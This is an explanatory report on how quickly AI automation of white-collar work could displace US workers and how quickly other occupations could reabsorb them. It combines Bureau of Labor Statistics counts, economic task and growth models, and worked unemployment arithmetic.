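# How fast could automation of white-collar work displace US workers, and how fast could the economy reabsorb them?

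## What is white-collar service work, and how much of US employment is it?

White-collar workers manage, advise, calculate, teach, write, sell and keep records, mostly producing documents, decisions and conversations. Under the broadest definition, they make up about 62 percent of employed people in the United States, or roughly 100 million. Most work in services, the part of the economy that sells things other than physical goods. Artificial intelligence can now do a growing share of their work. If it came to do most or all of it, workers would lose their jobs and find new ones at different speeds.

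Displacement is the loss of work when tasks pass to machines, through layoffs or through jobs that employers never fill. Reabsorption is the movement of displaced people into other paid work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, calculates the rise in unemployment above its normal level as the number of workers released by white-collar occupations minus the number taken in by other occupations. Applying this formula requires knowing how many people work in each group, and the counts differ considerably between sources.

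### Two ways of counting

Statisticians can sort workers by industry (what the employer sells) or by occupation (what the worker does). An accountant at a car plant has a white-collar occupation in a goods industry, while a janitor on a bank's payroll works in a service industry but doesn't do white-collar work.

Service industries include everything except farming, mining, construction and manufacturing, so hospitals, shops, trucking, banking and government all count. In 2025, they had 137.5 million of the 160.5 million US wage and salary jobs, or 86 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They also accounted for 14.5 million of the 16.4 million wage and salary jobs added between 2015 and 2025. In a BLS household survey that includes the self-employed, the share is slightly lower, at about 83 percent of workers outside farming.

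Much service-industry employment has little to do with offices. Private health care and social assistance is the largest service industry, with 23.3 million jobs. Retail has 15.4 million, and hotels and restaurants have 14.2 million. Many of these people do work that must be done where the customer is, such as cooking, cleaning, guarding, or helping a patient out of bed. The Bureau calls such jobs "service occupations", a much smaller category than service industries.

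White-collar workers therefore have to be identified by occupation. The usual source is the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that also produces the unemployment rate. Korinek and colleagues count twelve of its 22 major occupational groups as white-collar, those covering management, professional, sales and office work, and treat the other ten as the rest of the economy. The table shows the 2025 shares from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the number of people each implies, out of 163.5 million employed.

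| Occupations | Share of employment, 2025 | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 19.0% | 31.1 |
| Professional (including nurses, teachers, engineers, lawyers) | 24.6% | 40.2 |
| Sales | 8.7% | 14.2 |
| Office and administrative support | 10.1% | 16.5 |
| **All white-collar occupations** | **62.4%** | **102.0** |
| Service (care aides, food, cleaning, security, personal care) | 16.7% | 27.3 |
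| Transport and moving goods | 7.3% | 11.9 |
| Construction and extraction | 5.2% | 8.5 |
| Production (mostly factory work) | 4.8% | 7.8 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 3.1% | 5.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.6% | 1.0 |

The share may have risen slightly. In October 2026 the same groups made up 63.3 percent of 164.2 million employed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though a single month's figure is noisier than an annual average. In 2025, 72 percent of employed women did white-collar work, compared with 54 percent of employed men.

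The other count in circulation is less than a third of that size. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US. The report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, some 1.5 million below the pre-pandemic trend. This is almost certainly a count by industry, because finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services together have 32.0 million jobs in the Bureau's 2025 figures. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, uses a grouping of this kind elsewhere. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), he calls it the white-collar core, and it accounts for 20 percent of US employment and more than 40 percent of GDP.

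A count of white-collar service work by industry includes bankers, programmers, consultants and lawyers. It also includes workers at security firms, cleaning contractors and waste collection companies, because these are classed as business services. It leaves out hospital billing clerks, school principals, store managers and city planners, as well as many white-collar workers in manufacturing. Between 2015 and 2025, manufacturers cut 244,000 production jobs and added 358,000 in management and business, according to Labor Department figures reported in International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026).

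So a 10 percent fall in white-collar employment means a loss of about 10 million jobs under the wide definition and 3 million under the narrow one. The reported shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is nearly 5 percent of the narrow total and 1.5 percent of the wide one. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (June 2026) described a bad market for many professionals inside a fairly healthy national one. The narrow definition helps explain how both could be true, because the jobs under most threat were a small part of total employment.

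Neither count measures the work that a computer could do remotely. The narrow count leaves out many desk jobs, while the wide one includes nurses, primary school teachers and supermarket cashiers, who spend much of their day on tasks that require them to be physically present. Korinek and colleagues defend their classification by arguing that AI use at work is concentrated almost entirely in the twelve groups. They acknowledge that any two-way split is a simplification, because exposure varies widely and many other occupations involve some cognitive work. The wide count is the better starting point for estimating what would happen if all white-collar work were automated, but it is an upper bound.

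### Tasks, jobs and full automation

A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A job is a bundle of tasks. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a lawyer who handles a company's contracts spends 12 hours reviewing contracts from suppliers, 10 drafting new ones, 6 looking up the law, 8 in negotiations and meetings with managers, and 4 checking and signing off final versions.

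Suppose the company buys software that marks unusual clauses, and the lawyer uses it to review the week's contracts in 6 hours instead of 12. This is augmentation, in which a person does the task with a machine's help. If the software reviews the contracts without the lawyer, that is automation, and it frees all 12 hours. In practice a firm can do both at once, automating the review of some contracts this year and leaving others to the lawyer. Korinek and colleagues therefore distinguish a task from its instances, where an instance is one performance of the task, such as reviewing one contract.

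With review automated, each lawyer still has 28 hours of work a week, so the job survives. But a company with ten such lawyers now has 280 hours of legal work a week, enough for seven people. If it wants no more legal work than before, it can do without three lawyers, even though no job has been fully automated. Whether the company would want more legal work once it became cheaper is a separate, important question. Automating the whole job would mean automating all five tasks, including the negotiation and the signature, and then the company would need no contract lawyers however much legal work it wanted.

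Full automation of white-collar work is the case in which machines do every task in every white-collar occupation more cheaply than people, and employers use them for all of it. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a firm compares the unit costs of a person and a machine for each instance of a task and uses whichever is cheaper. The human cost is *w*/(*Aα*<sub>L</sub>), where *w* is the wage, *α*<sub>L</sub> is the worker's productivity at that task and *A* is the general stock of know-how that raises everyone's productivity. The machine's cost is *r*/*α*<sub>K</sub>, the rental price of the equipment divided by its productivity at the same task. If a lawyer earning $90 an hour reviews three contracts in that time, each review costs $30. The firm would use software that does an equally good review for $2, but not software that charges $40, however capable it was. Because the human cost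 depends on the wage, a large enough fall in lawyers' pay could return some of the work to them.

Even where a machine is cheaper than a worker, its use takes time to spread, so full automation is far beyond any published scenario for the near future. In the most extreme of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, with a tenth of that still done jointly with a person. Their model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. They classify nurses as white-collar workers, but software that read every chart and wrote every note still could not change a dressing. Fully automating all 102 million jobs would therefore require robots as well as software.

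### Unemployment, participation and net job loss

Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and the participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, 163.5 million people were employed and 7.3 million were unemployed, an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent. Another 102.8 million, including students, retired people and parents at home, were outside the labour force. The participation rate was 62.4 percent, which is by coincidence the same as the white-collar share of employment, so the two are easy to confuse.

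In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 60 have jobs, 3 are looking for work and 37 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 percent. An insurance office then replaces ten clerks with software, and a hospital, a builder and a restaurant create six new jobs and hire six of the clerks. The gross loss is ten jobs and the net loss is four. If two of the remaining four clerks keep looking and two retire early, the unemployment rate rises to 5 out of 61, or 8.2 percent. If all four stop looking, it rises only to 5.1 percent, and if all four keep looking, it rises to 11.1 percent, although the same number of people are out of work in each case.

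This is why the unemployment rate alone is a poor measure of displacement and has to be read alongside the labor force participation rate. The gross figure also matters because the net count doesn't measure changes in pay. Six clerks found other work, but a claims clerk who now waits tables may earn less. The town could also have lost its ten jobs without any layoffs, if the office had stopped replacing clerks who left. The people harmed would then have been those leaving school or college who were never hired.

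The same arithmetic on a national scale gives very different results for the two counts of white-collar work. If a tenth of white-collar jobs vanished, nobody found other work and everybody kept looking, unemployment would rise from 4.3 percent to about 6.2 percent on the narrow count and about 10.3 percent on the wide one. The lower figure would be high by recent standards, and the higher one would exceed the 9.7 percent of 1982, the highest annual average since at least 1955.

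### The work that would be left

Americans who left farms, and later factories, moved largely into services. Service work still needed people because the machines that displaced farm and factory workers could plough or weld but could not keep accounts, teach or sell insurance. White-collar automation would affect the jobs that those workers, or their children, moved into.

If automation of white-collar work were complete, the remaining jobs would be those in the bottom half of the table: care aides, cooks, cleaners and guards, drivers and warehouse workers, the building trades, mechanics, factory hands and farm workers. These occupations employed about 61.5 million people in 2025, or 37.6 percent of the total. They would have to grow to more than two and a half times their present size to employ all 102 million white-collar workers as well. Unemployment is also already higher in these occupations.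 The March 2026 counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026) give an unemployment rate of about 3.0 percent among white-collar workers and 5.5 percent among everyone else. The rate in construction was 7.6 percent, although winter weather probably accounts for some of that.

It is also not obvious that the people would fit the jobs. Office and administrative support alone employed 15 percent of working women in 2025, while construction employed 0.5 percent.

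Official forecasts don't project change on this scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, over the decade to 2035, partly because of AI, while computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent. The Bureau says in the same release that it adjusts conservatively for new technology, so these figures are weak evidence against a faster change. They are more useful as a measure of the economy's ordinary pace of job growth. The Bureau projects 5.9 million additional jobs across all occupations over the decade, about one for every seventeen white-collar workers.

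## How does automating a task change employment and pay?

When software takes over a task, the employer's costs fall, customers may buy more, and the money they save can pay for work elsewhere. The size of these indirect effects determines whether machines could take over most of the 102 million white-collar jobs without a lasting fall in employment or pay. Economists analyse these effects with the task model.

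### The task model

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) contains an early version of the model, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed the version most often used today. The model treats production as a long list of tasks. For each task, the firm uses a person or a machine, whichever costs less, as the company in the earlier example did when it compared a $30 contract review by a lawyer with a $2 review by software.

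Automating the reviews directly lowers demand for lawyers. Each contract takes less labour and more capital, so a smaller share of its value goes to pay. Economists call this the displacement effect. But each review also costs $28 less, and the company or its customers can spend that money on more contracts or on something else. This is the productivity effect, and it raises demand for the tasks that people still do, inside and outside the firm.

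New tasks in which people have the advantage can also appear, such as auditing the software or advising clients who never used to hire a lawyer. This is the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) show in *Automation and New Tasks* that automation always lowers the labour share, while new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Automation can raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on whether the productivity effect outweighs displacement.

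The size of the saving therefore matters. If the software cost $29 per review instead of $2, the company would still switch and the lawyers would lose the same 12 hours a week, but the saving would be $1 instead of $28 and there would be almost no productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" if they are just good enough to replace people but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. A mediocre technology can therefore harm workers more than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks.

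Acemoglu and Restrepo also used industry data to estimate the net result of these effects in the United States. They attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their data predate today's AI, but they show that new tasks don't automatically keep pace with automation.

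### Output, the labour share and total pay

Total pay (the wage bill) is by definition output multiplied by the labour share, so workers as a group gain only if that product rises.

In an economy that produces $100 and pays 60 percent of it to workers, workers receive $60. If automation cuts the labour share to 50 percent, output must rise by 20 percent, to $120, to keep total pay at $60. Each further ten-point fall requires a larger percentage increase in output. A fall from 50 to 40 percent requires another 25 percent, and a fall from 40 to 30 percent requires another 33 percent. By then output has doubled to $200, and workers still receive $60 in total.

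The effect on total pay also depends on how fast the labour share falls. An economy growing 2 percent a year takes about nine years to grow 20 percent. If the labour share fell by ten points over those nine years, total pay would end where it began. If it fell by ten points in three years, the economy would have to grow more than 6 percent a year to keep total pay from falling.

The identity covers total pay, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, and employment and average pay can move in opposite directions. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as it includes a task only a person can do. Near full automation, total labour income in their model can shrink because fewer jobs are left, while average income in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average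 pay figures could therefore look healthy during heavy job losses.

### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

The size of the productivity effect depends on how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the relative quantities of two things when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and buyers switch heavily to whichever becomes cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

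Signing a contract requires both a review and a negotiation. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, and the price of reviews falls to a quarter of its former level relative to the price of negotiation. The company then buys twice as many reviews for each hour of negotiation, so its spending on reviews falls by half relative to its spending on negotiation. A larger share of its legal budget goes to the negotiators, who are still people, and their time becomes scarcer and better paid.

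Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build an entire economy on this assumption. Machines can do a fraction Φ of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. The economy has a stock of capital *K* and a number of workers *L*. As long as labour is scarce, output is

*Y* = *A*[*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>Φ<sup>1/σ</sup> + *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>(1−Φ)<sup>1/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

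where *A* is the general level of productivity. If σ is 0.5 and *A*, *K* and *L* are all equal to 1, this reduces to *Y* = 1/(Φ² + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is (1−Φ)²*Y*². The table follows from these two formulas.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 99% | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 94% | 1.38 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 84% | 1.46 |
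| 40% | 1.92 | 69% | 1.33 |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the many that remain. After about 30 percent of tasks are automated, wages fall because displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of human tasks, where each extra hour is worth less, and the fall in labour's share of income outweighs the growth of output. At 50 percent, labour is no longer scarcer than capital. People then earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, and further automation changes nothing unless the economy builds more machines.

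With more capital, wages rise for longer as automation proceeds, then fall more abruptly. Korinek and Suh also model an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and σ at 0.2, which makes tasks strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent as automation reaches 91 percent. In this model, therefore, rising wages don't show that further automation will be harmless.

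If AI automated only white-collar work, hands-on work would become the scarce complement. A hospital whose billing and diagnosis cost nothing would still need people to move and wash patients. But the value of σ in these examples is assumed, not measured, and Korinek and Suh also assume that every worker can do every remaining task. In practice, a displaced lawyer would have to learn nursing or plumbing before benefiting from its rising value.

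### When cheaper services create more jobs

Within a single industry, the effect of automation on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity sold when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment in an industry as the quantity sold divided by output per worker. In a competitive industry, the price falls as output per worker rises, so a 1 percent rise in productivity changes employment by the elasticity minus 1, in percent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

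Suppose software cuts the time that each legal case takes by 30 percent, at negligible cost, and law firms pass the whole saving on to clients. An industry that needed 100 lawyers now needs 70 for the same number of cases. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, extra demand brings employment back to 84. If it is 1, all 100 keep their jobs, and if it is 1.5, the industry hires 20 more.

Bessen uses this to explain why employment in American cotton, steel and car making grew for decades during very rapid mechanisation and then collapsed. The power loom reached US textile mills in 1814, when cloth was expensive. As the price fell, people bought more clothing, and then began using cloth for things that had been too expensive before, such as curtains. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry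 needed more than three times as much labour. Steel followed a similar path after American mills adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and so did cars after Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

Eventually most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. Productivity kept rising, so employment fell. Broadwoven textile mills employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

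Demand for some white-collar services could grow a great deal as prices fall, as demand for cloth did after 1814. Many people who would like a lawyer, a private tutor or a financial adviser can't afford one. Demand for payroll processing or insurance paperwork is probably closer to saturation, since few firms would buy more of either at a lower price.

However, Bessen's argument applies to technology that makes workers more productive, not to full automation. Cheaper cloth created jobs because every loom still needed someone to tend it. If software handles a legal case from start to finish, even a hundredfold increase in cases creates no work for lawyers. Elastic demand can therefore delay job losses while an industry is partly automated, but it can't prevent them once machines do all the work. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment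 but may well force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries that require new skills.

William Baumol explained in 1967 why workers end up in the industries that technology improves least. If productivity rises quickly in factories and slowly in services, and people want both goods and services, factories need fewer and fewer workers and the rest move into services. Services also become more expensive relative to goods, because service employers must pay enough to attract workers who have become more productive in factories.

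In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, people always consume office services and hands-on care in equal amounts. At first, 50 office workers produce 50 units of office services and 50 carers produce 50 units of care. If office productivity doubles, about 33 office workers and 67 carers can produce about 67 units of each. About 17 people change jobs, and consumption rises by a third. If machines then took over all office work at negligible cost, all 100 workers could become carers, and consumption would be double its original level.

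This is the optimistic case for white-collar automation in its simplest form. With today's employment shares, hands-on output would rise to about 2.7 times its present level. But that calculation assumes that machines cost almost nothing, that people want to consume that much more hands-on work, that former office workers do it as well as current workers, that it needs no additional trucks, buildings or tools, and that robots don't take it over. Baumol's sector of slow productivity growth was services in general, and AI would shrink it to the services that require a human body.

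Bessen points out that Baumol's account does not explain why workers moved into cotton and steel mills in the nineteenth century, when output per worker there grew by about 3 percent a year, faster than the 2.3 to 2.6 percent in corn, oats and wheat. Faster productivity growth pushes workers out of an industry only once demand for its product stops growing quickly enough to offset it, so how quickly demand for office services is satisfied would determine when workers began moving to hands-on work.

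### Which tasks the machine takes

Two occupations that lose equal amounts of work to computers can fare very differently, and industry averages hide these differences. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups spent much of their time in 1980 on routine tasks that computers later took over. The table gives the paper's estimates, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

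| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed the simpler work, such as recording transactions, and left problem-solving that required training. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers removed the more skilled work, such as calculating prices, and left counting, weighing and shelving. Many more people could then do the job, so employment rose and pay fell.

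To check that this holds beyond two occupations, they rated a task as more expert if its official description used rare words specific to a field. They then compared the government's task lists for 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained, and matched the results with pay and employment in 303 occupations. Occupations that lost their expert tasks saw pay fall and employment rise relative to others, and occupations that lost their inexpert tasks saw the reverse. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank.

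Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation of the pattern for accounting clerks. Once bookkeeping became cheap, firms may not have needed any more of it, as with cloth. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1.

The theory also assumes that some tasks remain and that people in the occupation must do them. It therefore describes partial automation. If an office job is fully automated, no expertise remains to reward. The theory is more useful for analyzing the jobs that displaced workers might enter. Autor and Thompson assume that nearly everyone can do basic physical tasks, such as packing light boxes, without training. On that assumption, warehouses and shops could take in displaced office workers quickly, but the extra applicants would hold pay down. Barriers to entry protect the pay of electricians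 and nurses but also slow reabsorption into those jobs.

AI could lower some of those barriers. If software diagnosed the fault and told a repair worker which part to replace, more people could do repairs, and the pay of existing mechanics would probably fall. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI can raise the barriers to elite occupations and open other work to more people. In hands-on occupations, easier entry would help more people find jobs but lower the pay for those jobs.

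### The race between automation and capital

So far the stock of machines has been fixed. Korinek and Suh then ask what happens as the economy builds more machines while technology advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

Their central condition is that capital per worker, *K*/*L*, is greater than Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks automated. As long as this holds, labour remains scarcer than capital and wages stay above the return on capital. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the limit is 50 percent of tasks, as in the table above. With ten units of capital per worker, it is 91 percent. Each advance in automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks and leaves fewer for people, while each addition to capital raises the limit. Wages rise or fall depending on which process is faster.

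Korinek and Suh model an economy in which the tasks left to people shrink by a constant percentage every year. Wages eventually collapse if that percentage exceeds the long-run growth rate of capital, which is 18 percent a year with their parameter values. Below 18 percent, wages keep growing. Their growth rises with the rate of automation until that rate reaches 9 percent, then falls. When the tasks shrink by 1 percent a year, wages and output both grow at about 2 percent.

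The 18 percent threshold assumes that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year in a highly automated economy, and is not an estimate for the United States. If each unit of capital produced a quarter of a unit, the formula would give a threshold of 5.5 percent. The useful result is that a threshold exists and depends on how fast an economy can build machines.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

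| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Grow steadily along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

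With their starting values, the collapse is a fall of about 64 percent. It comes before full automation because automation advances faster than the economy can accumulate capital.

Korinek and Suh's bout of automation resembles a rapid takeover of white-collar work alone, and they give the automation of cognitive jobs as an example of how it could begin. In their scenario, pay falls when displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and recovers once the economy has enough equipment for labour to be scarce again. The recovery takes most of a decade and depends on new capital earning a very high return once labour has become cheap.

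Korinek and Suh's model has no separate category for physical work. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and they note that walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes a great deal. They expect robotics to affect non-routine manual jobs in much the same way as AI affects cognitive ones. If they are right, physical work will protect workers only temporarily, and the AGI scenarios are the relevant ones. If robots lag behind software for decades, many tasks will remain that only people can do, and the outlook for wages is much better.

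The model also treats all capital as interchangeable. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where new automation requires specialised equipment, such as AI chips, that the economy hasn't yet built. At first, the chip shortage delays displacement, and people go on doing the newly automatable tasks. Wages then fall as the chips arrive, and rise again once the chips have replaced everyone in those tasks.

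Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Construction and farming, two of the occupations that would have to take in displaced office workers, both depend heavily on land. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress raises the value of everything, including labour.

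Models of automation also differ in who pays for the new machines. In the Korinek and Suh model, a single representative household earns all the income and does all the saving. Edhan and Hellman separate workers from the owners of capital and of AI, and show that rapid automation can undermine itself by reducing the wages from which workers save. It becomes self-financing only once machine owners earn enough to pay for further investment. In their model, whether pay falls as AI capacity grows depends on how closely AI substitutes for people.

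### Pay after full automation

When machines can do everything, wages make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the research on this case and conclude that wages could rise or fall. This depends on whether doubling every input would double output, how heavily production relies on natural resources, and whether new technology favours labour or capital.

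*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing capacity, or compute, can do any kind of work and its supply grows without limit. An hour of a person's work is then worth as much as the compute needed to do it. If replicating an hour of a lawyer's most demanding work takes $8 of compute, the lawyer earns about $8 an hour, regardless of their former salary. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy, so labour's share of income approaches zero as compute grows.

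Some work might stay with people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stand still without holding back growth. Bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods, and feeding and sheltering people. Supplementary work includes hospitality, design, customer support and the courts. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. Those people earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because firms would automate the work if they earned more.

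Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI. Competition for workers would keep it from falling below that level, because if it did, a representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and be better off.

This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute, where people do everything themselves. Korinek and Suh's wages also never fall below the level of an economy without machines, as the first and last rows of the earlier wage table show. Their wages collapse from the much higher level that workers reach when machines help with part of the work. American workers already have a great deal of equipment, so Restrepo's proof doesn't guarantee that they will keep today's pay. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs other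 limited resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

Restrepo assumes that computer systems can operate whatever machinery a task needs, and he counts the energy as part of compute. His model therefore covers the automation of physical work as well as office work. If AI could do every office task but no physical ones, many of his bottlenecks, such as delivering goods and building homes, would still need people. By his definition, the value of an unautomated bottleneck grows without limit as the rest of the economy expands, so the people doing that work would become very well paid, at least until robots could replace them.

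Restrepo's conclusions also concern a distant limit. He estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. By those estimates, a billion brains still have at least ten thousand times the capacity of all computers, although better algorithms could let computers do the same work with far fewer operations.

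The transition could be smooth or rough, depending on whether compute or algorithms are the bottleneck. If compute is the bottleneck, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, so workers shift gradually from one task to the next and total pay rises throughout. If algorithms are the bottleneck, compute is already plentiful when a new capability arrives, so firms adopt it at once and employment in that task drops immediately. When machines learn the last task that a group of workers can do, their pay falls abruptly to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large premiums in the meantime. If white-collar automation came before robotics, it would create this kind of divide, and mechanics and care workers would fare better for a time.

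In both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, pay adjusts immediately and workers move to the remaining tasks without losing any time. Everyone who wants to work has a job at the going wage, so displacement lowers wages but never causes unemployment. Neither model includes workers like a claims clerk who spends eight months looking for work before retraining as a care aide. Korinek and Suh list adjustment costs among the things still to add to their model.

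## When would displacement outrun reabsorption?

The number of people unemployed at any moment depends on two monthly rates. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs and become unemployed. The job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find work.

### The steady unemployment rate

Let *u* be the unemployment rate, so that 1 − *u* is the share of the labour force with a job. Each month *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force becomes unemployed and *fu* finds work. If more people lose jobs than find them, unemployment rises. A larger pool of searchers then produces more hires, until inflow and outflow match. At that point *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which rearranges to

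*u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) shows that 1.56 million of 163.2 million employed people became unemployed between September and October, and 1.87 million of 7.11 million unemployed people found work. Because single months are noisy, it is safer to average these figures with the Bureau's figures for the previous five months, which gives about 0.9 percent for *s* and 25 percent for *f*.

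With those values the formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.5 percent, but the actual rate in October was 4.1 percent. The gap comes from people outside the labour force, whom the formula leaves out. In an average month about 1.86 million of them started looking for work, while 1.61 million unemployed people stopped looking. Adding the difference, 0.25 million, to the monthly separations brings the result to 4.1 percent.

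Doubling the separation rate would raise the unemployment rate given by the formula from 3.5 to 6.7 percent, and halving the job-finding rate would have the same effect. Unemployment could therefore nearly double without any extra layoffs if people who lose their jobs took twice as long to find new ones.

### Displaced workers multiplied by search time

If a searcher has a chance *f* of finding work each month, the average search lasts 1/*f* months, or four months at 25 percent. Suppose an insurer lays off one clerk a month and each clerk takes eight months to find work. Once the layoffs have gone on for eight months, eight clerks are searching at any given time, and from then on one finds a job as another joins the queue. The same holds for any steady flow:

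extra unemployed people = workers displaced each month × average search in months

Only the average matters. The answer is still eight if half the clerks take two months and half take fourteen.

If 103 million jobs, roughly all of today's white-collar employment, disappeared at a steady rate over ten years, about 0.86 million workers would lose their jobs each month. If they took an average of three months to find new work, an extra 2.6 million people would be unemployed at any time. That is 1.5 percent of the labour force, which was 170.7 million in October according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). An average search of eight months would leave an extra 6.9 million people unemployed, adding 4 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and a search of 24 months would leave an extra 20.6 million unemployed, adding 12 points.

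The two shorter search times come from a survey. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues told 10,980 US adults that a normal job search takes about three months, then asked them to estimate the search of a worker who loses a job to AI in 2030 and has to change occupation. The median answer was about eight months, and the middle half of the answers ran from roughly five to twenty months. These are the public's guesses. The third search time, 24 months, is a pessimistic case just above that range.

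The table repeats the sum for other speeds, and for the narrow count of 32 million white-collar jobs.

| Jobs lost | Period | Displaced each month | Added unemployment, 3-month search | 8-month search | 24-month search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 million | 5 years | 1.72 million | 3.0 points | 8.0 points | 24.1 points |
| 103 million | 10 years | 0.86 million | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 12.1 points |
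| 103 million | 20 years | 0.43 million | 0.8 points | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 32 million | 5 years | 0.53 million | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 32 million | 10 years | 0.27 million | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 32 million | 20 years | 0.13 million | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

Halving the period over which jobs are lost adds as much to unemployment as doubling the time workers take to find new ones. With eight-month searches, the loss of all 103 million jobs would have to be spread over about 40 years, roughly a working life, to add no more than one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

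Unemployment takes time to reach these steady levels. If searches average 24 months, unemployment gets about two-thirds of the way there in two years and nine-tenths in five. If displacement stopped, a fifth of the extra unemployed would still be searching a year later with an eight-month average search, and three-fifths with a 24-month average.

Assuming an even pace is optimistic. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and Korinek and colleagues build that S-shaped curve into their scenarios. If half of the 103 million jobs disappeared in two of the ten years, 2.1 million people would lose work each month during those two years. Even with eight-month job searches, added unemployment would peak at nearly 10 percentage points instead of 4.

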